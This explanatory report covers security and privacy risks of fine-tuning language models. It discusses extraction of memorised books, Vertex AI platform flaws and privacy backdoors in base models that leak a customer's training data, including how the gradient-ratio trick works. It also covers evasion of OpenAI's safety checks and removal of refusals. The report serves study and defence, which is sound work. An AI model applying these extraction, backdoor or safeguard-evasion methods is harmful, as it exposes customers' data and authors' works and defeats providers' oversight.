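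Differential privacy hurts model performance more when the dataset is small. The formula adds noise once per batch and divides it by the batch size, B, so larger batches reduce its effect. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that the method generally needs large datasets and very large batches. A customer who follows OpenAI's advice to start with 50 examples has too little data for either. In the hospital experiments, differential privacy lowered the task score from 0.72 to 0.70 on the 26,306 discharge summaries, but from 0.86 to 0.55 on 2,553 pathology reports. The two tasks differed, so dataset size may not be the only reason for the difference.

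Differential privacy also cannot stop a model from guessing information it could guess before fine-tuning. On a synthetic financial dataset, Szep and colleagues extracted 3,402 names from the original model, 3,601 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 3,563 after differentially private fine-tuning.

They also tried training the finished model to prefer text with the personal data masked. On Llama 3.1 8B and the discharge summaries, this reduced the number of correctly completed names from 48 to 3, compared with 50 under differential privacy. The task score fell from 0.74 to 0.70 with masked-text training and to 0.72 with differential privacy. On the 1B model, however, differential privacy gave more consistent reductions across repeated runs.

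## Fine-tuned models that reproduce copyrighted books

In OpenAI's experiments with planted secrets, the model learned the secrets from the customer's file. Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text that it memorised in pretraining, its original training on a large collection of documents.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced long passages from published books that were not in the fine-tuning data. A company building a writing assistant might choose the same task, so a customer could cause this problem by accident.

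### Earlier extraction work

Researchers already knew that chat models store text they rarely output. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. They concluded that training a model to be a well-behaved assistant does not remove what it has memorised. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), Nasr, Rando and colleagues recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar models, partly by fine-tuning them to continue raw text as they had before their assistant training.

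These were mostly short fragments. Work in this area usually counts text as memorised verbatim when at least 50 tokens in a row match. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) later combined fine-tuning with specially built prompts and reported extraction rates of up to 18.8% on Llama 3 70B. Liu and colleagues recovered much longer passages with prompts that described the plot instead of quoting the book's opening words.

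### The experiment and its measures

The researchers divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise them. In training, the model learned to produce the original excerpt from its summary. In testing, it received summaries of a different book and wrote 100 replies to each.

The 81 test books came from 47 authors. For 30 of the books, by 15 authors, the training data consisted of other books by the same author. For the remaining 51, by 32 authors, it consisted only of books by Haruki Murakami.

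The main measure, book memorization coverage, is

coverage = (words of the book inside a match) / (all words in the book)

where a match is a run of at least five consecutive words that appears in both the book and a reply. It can come from any reply and any part of the book. The researchers left out phrases that the model could have copied from the summary. They pooled all the replies, which came to about 30,000 for an average book and model.

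Coverage treats long and short matches alike. One reply that reproduces 200 words of a 100,000-word novel adds 0.2 percentage points, and so do 40 scattered five-word phrases. The researchers therefore also recorded the longest run of matching words in any single reply. The table gives the results for five of the books.

| Test book | Fine-tuned on | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Gemini 2.5 Pro after | DeepSeek-V3.1 after | Longest run, any model |
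|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Never Let Me Go* | Same author | 8.4% | 60.8% | 54.6% | 49.6% | 225 words |
| *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* | Same author | 4.2% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 32.8% | 406 words |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | Murakami | 6.3% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 50.6% | 425 words |
| *Coraline* | Murakami | 7.9% | 91.9% | 75.9% | 63.3% | 394 words |
| *The Client* | Murakami | 7.7% | 47.2% | 47.6% | 51.1% | 27 words |

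### What "up to 60%" means

According to the paper, models trained on an author's other books reproduced as much as 60% of a test book. That figure, the highest of 90 results, came from GPT-4o on Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*. It means that about 60% of the novel's words fell inside a match of five or more words somewhere in the pooled replies. No single reply contained close to 60% of the book, and a user without a copy could not have told the correct phrases from the invented ones.

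Average coverage in these same-author tests was 35.2%, and about 90% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. Some of these matches are probably ordinary phrases, since coverage still averaged 11.1% when the researchers compared books with replies about unrelated books. Replies about the right book describe the same characters and events, so they may share more phrases with it by chance. On John Grisham's *The Client*, all three models covered about half the book without reproducing more than 27 words in a row. The long runs are therefore much better evidence of memorisation than the coverage figures.

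Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% across all 81 books, and its longest run was 26 words. It wrote its own version of each scene. The team didn't run the full comparison on the other two models because of the cost, but preliminary tests gave similar results.

Training on Murakami's books produced higher average coverage, 48.5%. The paper's most striking claim, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, comes from these tests. Reproduced runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*. The higher average is probably due to differences between the two groups of test books, not to Murakami's books being better training data than an author's own. The models generally reproduced popular books more fully, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of ratings on Goodreads, a book review site. Training on randomly chosen authors instead of Murakami changed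 coverage by only about 3% on average.

### Recall or imitation

Learning to write like a novelist might lead a model to match some phrases, but it can't plausibly explain a run of 425 words from *The Handmaid's Tale*, especially in a model fine-tuned only on another author. The summaries don't explain it either, because the overlap between a summary and its excerpt had almost no correlation with the longest match across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model.

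Liu and colleagues also ran a control experiment to test what the training data must contain. They trained some models to expand summaries of Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the pretraining data. They trained others on summaries of machine-written stories, which are almost certainly not in the pretraining data. The models trained on Woolf reproduced *The Handmaid's Tale* about as fully as those trained on Murakami, while the models trained on machine-written stories showed only a small rise in coverage and almost no long runs.

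Learning the task is therefore not enough to cause the effect. The researchers conclude that training on text the model has already memorised reopens access to other memorised text. The control supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others, because machine-written stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style and complexity. The test also used only one book.

The most direct evidence that the text was already stored comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both with and without assistant training. The version without assistant training reached 92.0% coverage, with matching passages of up to 2,680 words. In the assistant version, coverage of the test books fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning the assistant version on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

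### What this means for a provider

Assistant training evidently left the books' text in the model but made the model less likely to recite it. Fine-tuning can undo this learned behaviour, much as it can undo refusals of harmful requests. The original GPT-4o didn't refuse to expand the summaries, however. It tended to paraphrase, and fine-tuning made it quote instead.

A provider that tests fine-tuned models only on harmful requests would miss the copying, because a plot summary isn't a harmful request. Customers could miss it too. Among GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the summary described, so a customer who compared a reply with the summarised excerpt might not recognise the copied text.

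Reproducing copyrighted books directly harms authors and publishers, and it also creates legal risk for the provider. In two American cases in 2025, over Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, judges ruled that training on books was fair use, partly because they had no evidence that the models' output reproduced the books. Liu and colleagues argue that the ease of extracting books through fine-tuning could weaken this defence.

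Some models can reproduce books without fine-tuning, but the amount varies greatly between models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.5% of *1984* almost word for word without fine-tuning, while GPT-4.1 reproduced less than 4% of each of nine books.

### From famous books to private records

Models memorise famous books unusually easily because so many copies and excerpts exist. All but one of the 81 test books appear in pirated collections involved in lawsuits against AI companies, and many passages are also on ordinary websites. A private record may have appeared in the pretraining data only once or twice. According to the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), the success of data extraction is closely related to duplication in the pretraining data, which suggests that private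 records are much safer than famous books.

But fine-tuning can bring back some personal data. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company emails. They then trained the models on Wikipedia text, which made them worse at recalling the addresses. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on pairs it had generated itself. This last step increased the number of addresses the models recalled, out of 100 tested, by between 6 and 21. GPT-2 Medium, for example, went from 42 to 63.

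The researchers also applied GPT-2 Medium's adapters to a matching model that had never seen the 100 addresses. That model gave 13 correct addresses both with and without the adapters, presumably by guessing from the names. Fine-tuning had therefore made earlier training data easier to recover, rather than just teaching the model to guess better.

Other results from the same paper suggest that this works mainly for data with a pattern. When the addresses were random strings, a model that had originally learned 95% of them recalled 1% after the Wikipedia training and 2% after fine-tuning. With real addresses from outside Enron, which lacked the company's shared domain name, recovery rose only from 46.0% to 46.7%.

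Real records were more effective than generated ones. Fine-tuning on 50 real pairs raised recovery of the outside addresses to 80.7%. A customer who trains a model on its own contact list might therefore make the addresses of people not on the list easier to extract.

All these models had at most 4 billion weights, and the researchers had deliberately trained them on the records. Larger models generally memorise more, so the results may understate the risk for commercial models. But the study did not test records that appeared only once or twice in the training data. The risk is probably highest for personal details that many web pages repeat in a regular format, and low for a random password that appeared once.

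### Controls and what they miss

A provider can compare a model's output with an index of known text and block long matches. Gemini has such a filter, which returns an empty reply and the name of the matched book. In the experiments, it blocked some replies, including some from Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, but the replies that got through covered 85.1% of that book and included a run of 445 words.

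Exact matching can miss a passage because of small differences in the text. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest passages they had extracted from each book. On average, 61% of a book's passages appeared to be missing when the search required identical text, but only 26% when it ignored capitals and punctuation. A filter that required identical text could also miss passages, for instance if its copy of the book used a different style of quotation marks.

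Output filters also protect only the works in their index. A provider can index published books, but it can't collect everyone's private records without creating a new privacy risk. A customer who can download the fine-tuned model can also run it without the filter.

Removing duplicates before pretraining reduces memorisation. Only the company that trains the base model can do this, and it doesn't help with models already in service. Exact deduplication would also miss copies that differ only in punctuation, as many of the web copies did, and excerpts quoted in other documents. None of these studies tested how much deduplication reduces what fine-tuning can later recover. Leaving a work out of the pretraining data would be more reliable, if the company also found the copies and long quotations elsewhere in its data.

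A provider could also restrict training that rewards a model for reproducing existing text word for word. For example, it could reject files whose target replies match copyrighted books, which would have stopped the training on Murakami. But this check would have allowed training on Woolf's novels, which had a similar effect, and it could block a publisher that wanted to train on books it owned. Rejecting all published prose would exclude Woolf's novels too, but it would also block many legitimate writing tools.

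Limiting the number of fine-tuning examples would not help much. The smallest training set in the study had 329 examples, taken from Junot Díaz's other books, and DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on it still reproduced 116 consecutive words from *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*.

Training a model specifically to suppress the memorised data may hold up better under fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested one such unlearning method on GPT-2 Medium. In the stronger of two versions, the model gave 32% of the test addresses both before and after fine-tuning. In the milder version, the rate rose only from 71.0% to 71.3%. Unlearning prevented further recovery but left many addresses accessible. The provider must also know in advance which data to suppress.

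## Google Vertex AI: three leaks on shared infrastructure

The platform that stores and serves a fine-tuned model can leak the customer's data or the model itself, even if the model's replies never reveal a secret. Since 2024 Google has fixed three well-documented flaws of this kind in Vertex AI, its cloud platform for training and running models. The platform became Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Bachman, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*), but most reports on the flaws use the old name.

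A Google Cloud customer keeps its data and models in one or more projects, and several teams may share a project. Google trains and serves the customer's models in separate projects, where software runs under service accounts, which are identities for programs. Each account's permissions determine what the program can read or change. A flaw can therefore expose one customer to another, or one team to another within the same project.

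### ModeLeak: one team's models open to another

In November 2024, *ModeLeak*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed two related flaws. One involved custom training jobs, which run customers' own code. By default, the service account that ran these jobs could read and change everything in the project's file storage and read every table in its data warehouse. Someone permitted only to start training jobs could use this account to reach data that the project's owner had meant to keep from them.

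To exploit the other flaw, the researchers altered the software packaged with a model and deployed the model in their own test project. The software ran under a service account whose read-only permissions were enough to copy every other model deployed from the project, including those of other teams. They also copied the adapters of fine-tuned language models. Google's console did not let customers export these models, but the adapters were ordinary files in storage that the account could read.

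Unit 42 warns that a stolen adapter could expose sensitive information from the fine-tuning data. The researchers did not demonstrate this, and a thief may not have the base model required to use the adapter. But the theft itself is plausible, because an employee could download a tampered model from a public site and deploy it without knowing what it contained.

The training-job flaw gave a user with few permissions access to all the data in a customer's project, and the tampered model gave one deployment access to the others in the same project. The researchers also downloaded some of Google's internal software, but they did not show that either flaw exposed another customer's data.

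Google fixed both flaws, but similar default permissions remained elsewhere on the platform. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined Ray on Vertex AI, a service for large computing jobs. A user with a read-only role could take over its service account and then read and write the project's stored data. This account was of the same type as the one in the training-job flaw. Google told the researchers that the service was "working as intended".

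Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes the same weakness in Vertex AI's service for AI agents, where the default account could read every file stored in the customer's project. In response, Google documented the accounts more fully and advised customers to use their own service account with narrower permissions. It also confirmed that the default account could not alter the software images used in production, so an attacker could not use it to tamper with other customers' agents.

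### Replies sent to the wrong recipient

On 23 September 2025 Google discovered that Vertex AI was sending some replies to the wrong recipients. The fault affected streamed replies, which the server sends piece by piece as the model generates them. Requests and replies pass through proxies, servers that sit between the customer and the model. Some proxies mishandled an optional field in the request, which caused the proxies and model servers to mismatch requests and replies. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, the reply to one request could be sent in response to a later one.

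The fault affected Anthropic's Claude models, models from Mistral and AI21, and the open models that Google offered as a ready-made service, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. It also affected models that customers had deployed themselves on shared public endpoints. These could include open models the customers had fine-tuned. The fault did not affect Google's own models, such as Gemini. It also did not affect self-deployed models on dedicated endpoints, which carry only one customer's traffic, or on private endpoints, which customers reach over a private network.

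Google fixed the fault for Claude on 26 September and for everything else by 28 September. It said a limited number of replies were misrouted but gave no figure, and it did not say how often they went to a different customer. The flaw exposed replies, not stored datasets or model weights, but a reply can repeat private details from a prompt or secrets the model memorised during fine-tuning.

GCVE (2025), a database of security flaws, lists no known exploitation of the flaw, CVE-2025-11915. That is only partly reassuring, because the replies were misrouted without any attacker.

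### A model replaced during upload

In June 2026, Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* described a flaw in the Python software kit that customers install on their own machines to work with Vertex AI. The flaw let an outsider replace a customer's model.

When a customer uploaded a model, the kit first copied the files to a temporary storage area called a bucket. If the customer had not chosen a bucket, the kit built a predictable name from the project's ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an outsider could claim the name first, receive the customer's files and swap the model before Vertex AI read it. In Unit 42's test, the outsider had about 2.5 seconds to swap the model, and an automated swap took 1.4 seconds.

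The outsider needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public. The attack worked only if the customer used the default bucket name and did not yet have a bucket with that name in that region, as was common for new projects. It targeted customers who uploaded their own model files. A customer who uploads only example conversations and leaves the training to Google would not normally use this function.

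The swap led to a wider breach because of the file format. Many Python models use pickle, which can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. When the victim deployed the replaced model, the outsider's code ran on Google's servers and stole a service account's credentials. In the test environment, these gave access to other deployed models, including the trained weights of one, and to the names of the tables in the victim's data warehouse.

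The upload flaw therefore let an attacker cross from one customer to another, and the stolen credentials then let the attacker move between the victim's own deployments. The service account had the same name as the one the tampered model had used in ModeLeak, and it again had access to other deployments' models. Neither report explains whether Google's earlier fix was narrower than it appeared or the broad access had returned.

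Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026 and saw no sign that anyone had exploited it. On 31 March Google added a random string to the bucket name, which made it impractical to guess. On 15 April it added a check that the bucket belonged to the customer. NewReleases' *pypi google-cloud-aiplatform 1.148.0* lists this check among that version's bug fixes. The faulty code ran on customers' machines, so Google could not protect every customer by itself. The Hacker News (2026) advised customers to update the kit wherever they use it, including in notebooks and automated training pipelines.

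Google had already fixed a very similar flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for tracking training runs. According to a separate page of Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, predictable bucket names in that tool also let outsiders run code in another customer's environment and steal or poison models. Google fixed this in version 1.133.0 of the kit, but versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 still contained the upload flaw, which also involved a predictable name.

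### Base models built to leak

An attacker who supplies the base model can tamper with it before the customer starts fine-tuning, so that it captures the customer's training data. Researchers call this a privacy backdoor. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, set some of a model's units so that each would respond to very few inputs. A simple unit computes w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. When a training example activates the unit, one update changes them by

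Δw = −ηg·x and Δb = −ηg

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient at the unit's output. Dividing Δw by Δb gives x, the example itself. If one value in x is 0.7 and b changes by −2, the matching weight changes by −1.4, and −1.4 / −2 = 0.7. The same update usually switches the unit off, so later training does not overwrite the stored example.

Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from ViT, an image model, and BERT, a text model, by reading the fine-tuned weights. They tested only classifiers in which fine-tuning could change every weight. The tampering made the models less accurate. With queries alone, they could recover examples only from much simpler models.

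Another paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs only query access, including the model's probabilities, but reveals only whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training data. On GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model, tampering raised the share of training records detected from 4.9% to 87.4%, with a false alarm rate of 1%. When the victim trained an adapter instead of the whole model, the share rose from 2.0% to 32.6%. Each record appeared ten times in the training data, which made detection easier.

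Later work recovered whole prompts from larger models through queries alone. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained open models with a backdoor, a secret instruction that makes the model repeat users' messages from its training data. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on a customer's data and then exposed the customer's messages. In realistic conditions, the team recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 messages word for word. If the attacker knew the first word of every message, the figure rose to 94.9%. In one comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, the recovery rate was 39.6% with the backdoor and 9.1% without it.

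The attack relied on Zhang and colleagues training on the users' messages as well as the replies. Several open-source tools do this by default, but many customers could avoid it. Services that train only on replies should leak far fewer messages, although a similar backdoor might target the replies.

Other defences were less promising. More passes through the customer's data could make extraction more effective. Differential privacy reduced extraction, but again often made the model perform much worse. Feng and Tramèr also showed that a tampered model can leak nearly as much as a differential privacy guarantee permits. A weak guarantee, with ε above about 8, is therefore unsafe if the customer does not trust the base model.

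Researchers have since extended these attacks to other forms of fine-tuning. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers data by tampering with both the base model and the adapter modules. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a backdoor for federated training, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. The backdoor still works when most of the model uses adapters, but the layer that stores the examples must be trained in full.

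On a hosted service, the main danger comes from base models that outsiders publish. If the platform offers or imports such a model, its developer could use a backdoor in it to recover a customer's training data by querying the customer's public chatbot. A provider that trains its own model on customers' data already has the data and does not need a backdoor.

### Controls for the platform and the base model

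A dataset check would have missed all these problems because it examines the customer's examples, which were not at fault. In ModeLeak, the malicious code was in a training job or in the software packaged with a model. The misrouted replies involved no malicious file. In the upload flaw, the outsider replaced a sound model after the customer had prepared it. An attacker can also use a tampered base model to steal a clean dataset.

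The table shows how five controls would probably have affected each problem, judging by how the flaws worked. Nobody has tested the controls side by side.

| Control | ModeLeak | Misrouted replies | Upload flaw | Tampered base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | Limits what an attacker can reach | No effect | Limits damage after the swap | No effect |
| Separate storage and keys | Protects other deployments | No effect | Protects other deployments | No effect |
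| File format that cannot run code | Not enough alone | No effect | Blocks the code but not the swap | No effect |
| Checking a model's origin | Can keep out tampered models | No effect | Can detect the swap | Detects altered copies only |
| Dedicated endpoint | No effect | Prevents the leak | No effect | No effect |

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task requires. A training job needs only to read its own dataset and save its own model, so it should not run under an account that can read the whole project. Customers can also limit the damage. Unit 42 recommends letting very few people deploy models in projects that hold sensitive models, and keeping test projects separate from production.

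Each tenant should also have its own storage and encryption keys, but ModeLeak shows that separating tenants is not enough when several teams share a project. Separate keys for each deployment would help only if each deployment also had its own service account, because an attacker who takes over an account that can use every key can decrypt every deployment's data.

A format such as safetensors, which stores a model's weights without executable code, would have stopped the outsider's code from running after the upload swap. The outsider could still have substituted a model with harmful weights because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a safe format does not protect against backdoors in the weights. In ModeLeak, the researchers changed the software that ran the model, so the provider would have had to control or inspect that software as well as require a safe format.

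Checking a model's origin can catch some of these substitutions. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, so that customers can tell whether a downloaded copy has been altered. A platform could check uploads the same way, by comparing the file it is about to load with a checksum that the customer calculated beforehand and sent separately. A checksum can't show that the original developer was honest, so customers still have to decide whose base models to trust.

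Google Cloud recommends dedicated endpoints over shared public ones and says they isolate a customer's requests from other users' traffic. Dedicated endpoints address only the mixing of traffic, but customers can adopt them without waiting for a fix.

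## OpenAI's checks on datasets and models, and the closing of its service

Unlike the leaks on Google's platform, the problems OpenAI's checks are meant to catch come from the customer's own examples. The company screens the uploaded file, tests the trained model before release, and monitors the model's use afterwards. OpenAI is closing the service, and customers who still have access can start new jobs only until mid-December 2026. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working a month later.

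### The checks a job meets

The clearest account of the file screening is the message OpenAI sends when a file fails. A customer quoted it in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, an August 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to the message, OpenAI blocks a file if it "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or if it tries to make the model produce output that violates them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples, but the message gives no limit.

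Some tolerance is unavoidable because filters make mistakes. In another thread, *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, a customer reported that OpenAI's public moderation tool, which rates text for harmful content, had flagged 17 of 900 examples. Suppose that all 17 were harmless and that a filter flags harmless examples at this rate, 1.9%, independently of one another. The chance that it flags at least one example in a file of n is

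P = 1 − (1 − 0.019)ⁿ

Even an honest file of 50 examples has a chance above 60% of containing at least one flagged example, so a provider that allowed none would reject most honest customers. But a limit loose enough to accept them may also let through the few dozen poisoned records that an outsider needs to plant a trigger.

If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model and then tests it in 13 categories. Three cover hate, threatening hate and threatening harassment. Two cover self-harm, two cover sexual content (one of them for content involving minors) and two cover sensitive data. The other four are violence, illicit acts, propaganda, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if, in any category c,

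f_c / n_c > t_c

where n_c is the number of test results in the category, f_c is the number that fail, and t_c is the highest share of failures allowed.

After release, OpenAI continuously runs automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitors whether applications follow its usage policies, according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024).

### What the customer learns

If a model fails the tests, the customer can see which categories it failed in the record of the job. OpenAI suggests using these results to decide what to change before retraining. Its guide does not give the thresholds, the test questions or the number of questions in each category.

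Keeping these details private makes the tests harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how strict the tests are. Published experiments give some indication. Zhang and colleagues could use a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on harmless database queries, so it had apparently passed OpenAI's tests, yet it fulfilled 12.4% of their harmful requests. Murphy and colleagues could also use a version of GPT-4.1 whose refusals they had removed. A pass therefore doesn't mean that a model refuses as reliably as it did before fine-tuning. The results don't reveal OpenAI's thresholds, however, because its questions and standards may differ from the researchers'.

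Chance also affects whether a model close to a threshold passes. Suppose OpenAI asked 100 questions in a category and allowed five failures. It would block a model with a true failure rate of 4% about 21% of the time, and pass one with a true rate of 6% about 44% of the time. With 1,000 questions and 50 failures allowed, it would block the 4% model about 5% of the time. Having 13 categories adds to the problem, because an acceptable model with an independent 1% chance of failing each one would fail at least one 12% of the time.

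None of the categories deals specifically with insecure code, dishonesty or the copying of published books, all of which fine-tuning can cause. The two categories for sensitive data might catch some leaked personal details, but a general test would probably miss an access key that the model had memorised from the customer's file, because OpenAI would have to know what to ask for.

OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests. It scheduled its tool for this, the Evals platform, to shut down on 30 November 2026 and directed users to another tool, Promptfoo.

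### The cost to honest customers

Several forum users have complained that OpenAI rejected files its public moderation tool had passed. The customer in the August 2025 thread had run every example through the tool, which flagged none. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, from October 2025, another customer had lowered the tool's threshold to 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it still flagged nothing. OpenAI accepted that customer's file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, which suggests stricter screening for newer models. A third customer deleted every example the tool had flagged in any category, but OpenAI also rejected the remaining 6% of the data.

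The public tool is evidently a poor guide to whether a file will pass. OpenAI doesn't use the same categories in all its checks. For example, its *omni moderation information for developers* lists graphic violence as a separate category for the public tool, but the 13 tests of trained models have only one category for violence.

The file check's rejection may be correct even when the public tool accepts the same data. In the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier version of the tool flagged only about a fifth of the openly harmful examples, so a better file check should reject some data that the tool misses. The customers also had a reason to describe their data as clean, and other forum users could not inspect it.

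One case in the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* is easier to assess because the data were public. An academic could not train GPT-4o mini on SemEval 2018, a standard dataset for classifying the positions taken in tweets. The academic noted that the tweets contained political statements and offensive language. In a classification task, though, the target reply is usually a label. The training loss does not count the input, so the job would not directly train the model to write offensive tweets. Another customer in the thread had the same trouble with examples for content moderation, which have to include the kind of text the model should learn to recognise.

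Other customers got inconsistent results from OpenAI's checks. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, from July 2025, a customer reported that OpenAI was blocking data it had previously accepted and had treated two nearly identical jobs differently. The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* repeated an earlier GPT-4.1 mini job with the same data and settings, including the random seed, but the new model failed the safety tests that the first had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, so the cause was probably a fault in the tests.

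Image screening added another source of error. According to a user in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, OpenAI fetched and checked the image for each line of the file, and if an image failed to load, the customer got the same message as for a policy violation.

A customer loses more money if OpenAI wrongly flags a job after training rather than before it. In a 2026 thread, *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer reported paying $500 for a job that OpenAI then flagged for harassment. The customer said the data taught the model a small specialised programming language and did not contain "as much as a single negative word". The customer also said OpenAI had wrongly flagged several of their earlier jobs, but those had cost about $5 each and they had let the matter go.

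These complaints cannot show how often OpenAI wrongly blocks a job, since customers whose jobs succeed have little reason to post. OpenAI has reported that customers trained hundreds of thousands of models on the service. At that scale, a false positive rate of 1% would mean thousands of wrongly blocked jobs, but the true rate could be well above or below 1% and still produce only a handful of forum threads.

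The threads are better evidence that customers had trouble correcting a rejected file. One customer asked how anyone could know what to change if the problem was a single political comment among 1,000 examples. Naming the offending examples would help honest customers most, but it would also help someone trying to get harmful data accepted.

### What a check on single examples cannot see

Better filters could reduce both false alarms and missed examples, but they would leave a more basic limitation. Let s(x) be 1 if a screen flags example x and 0 if it does not. A provider that tolerates m flagged examples rejects a file when

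s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ) > m

If every example is acceptable on its own, the sum is zero, and the file passes even with m set to zero. The sum doesn't measure how the examples relate to one another, yet a model learns from those relations.

Suppose a bank uploads 1,000 past loan decisions, 500 from each of two districts with equally qualified applicants. If the bank approved half the applications from each district, a reviewer checking each record separately would accept them all, because approvals and refusals are both normal. If the bank instead approved everyone from one district and refused everyone from the other, the reviewer would have to accept that file too, because it contains only kinds of record that also appear in the first file. A model trained on the second file would probably learn to discriminate by district.

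Experiments by Clarke and colleagues showed that an example's effect can also depend on the other examples in the dataset. A screen would have given their poisoned examples the same scores with or without the clean ones.

In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's service and concluded that existing defences did not reliably prevent misuse.

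Checks that cover more than one example at a time do not have this weakness. In the loan file, a table of decisions by district would reveal the bias immediately. But the provider has to know which features to compare, and free text contains far more possible patterns than a two-column file.

Tests of the finished model remain useful, although they find only behaviour that the test questions bring out. Monitoring the model in use can catch some of the rest, particularly if the provider examines a customer's queries together. A provider can also have an AI auditor examine the whole fine-tuning job, or restrict who may submit one.

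### The closing of the service

In May 2026, OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which lets customers start their own training jobs. The table combines the steps in *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns, with later changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not queried a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
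| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano models shut down |
| 15 December 2026 | Remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini models shut down |

OpenAI originally planned to end new jobs on 6 January 2027, and its timetable still gave that date in mid-November. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) quotes a newer notice bringing the date forward by three weeks.

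OpenAI keeps existing fine-tuned models running until it retires their base models. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that the October shutdown of older base models had taken place. OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead, although its policy normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice, so the timing is not evidence of a safety problem.

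OpenAI explained why it was closing the whole service in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. It added that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The quoted explanation does not mention abuse. Customers on the forum guessed at other motives, including saving money (*OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*) and a shortage of computing capacity (*OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*).

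Customers who want to retrain will have no base model to move to on OpenAI's own service. Some can continue with Microsoft, which announced on its blog that it has extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for its current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

From 15 December, customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs with OpenAI, so they also lose a way to repair models that are still running. Retraining on a few safety examples restored GPT-4.1's refusals, but it requires a new job. For the remaining month, a customer who discovers that its model has lost its refusals would have to filter the model's replies or stop using it.

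## An AI auditor for fine-tuning jobs

OpenAI's file check can reject a dataset for the examples it contains, and its fixed tests ask every finished model much the same questions. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, October 2025) proposed having an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and choose its own next step, do the whole review. The agent reads the training data, questions the model before and after training, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. In the paper's main result, the agent detected 56.2% of harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 1%, but that figure is not robust.

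### How an audit works

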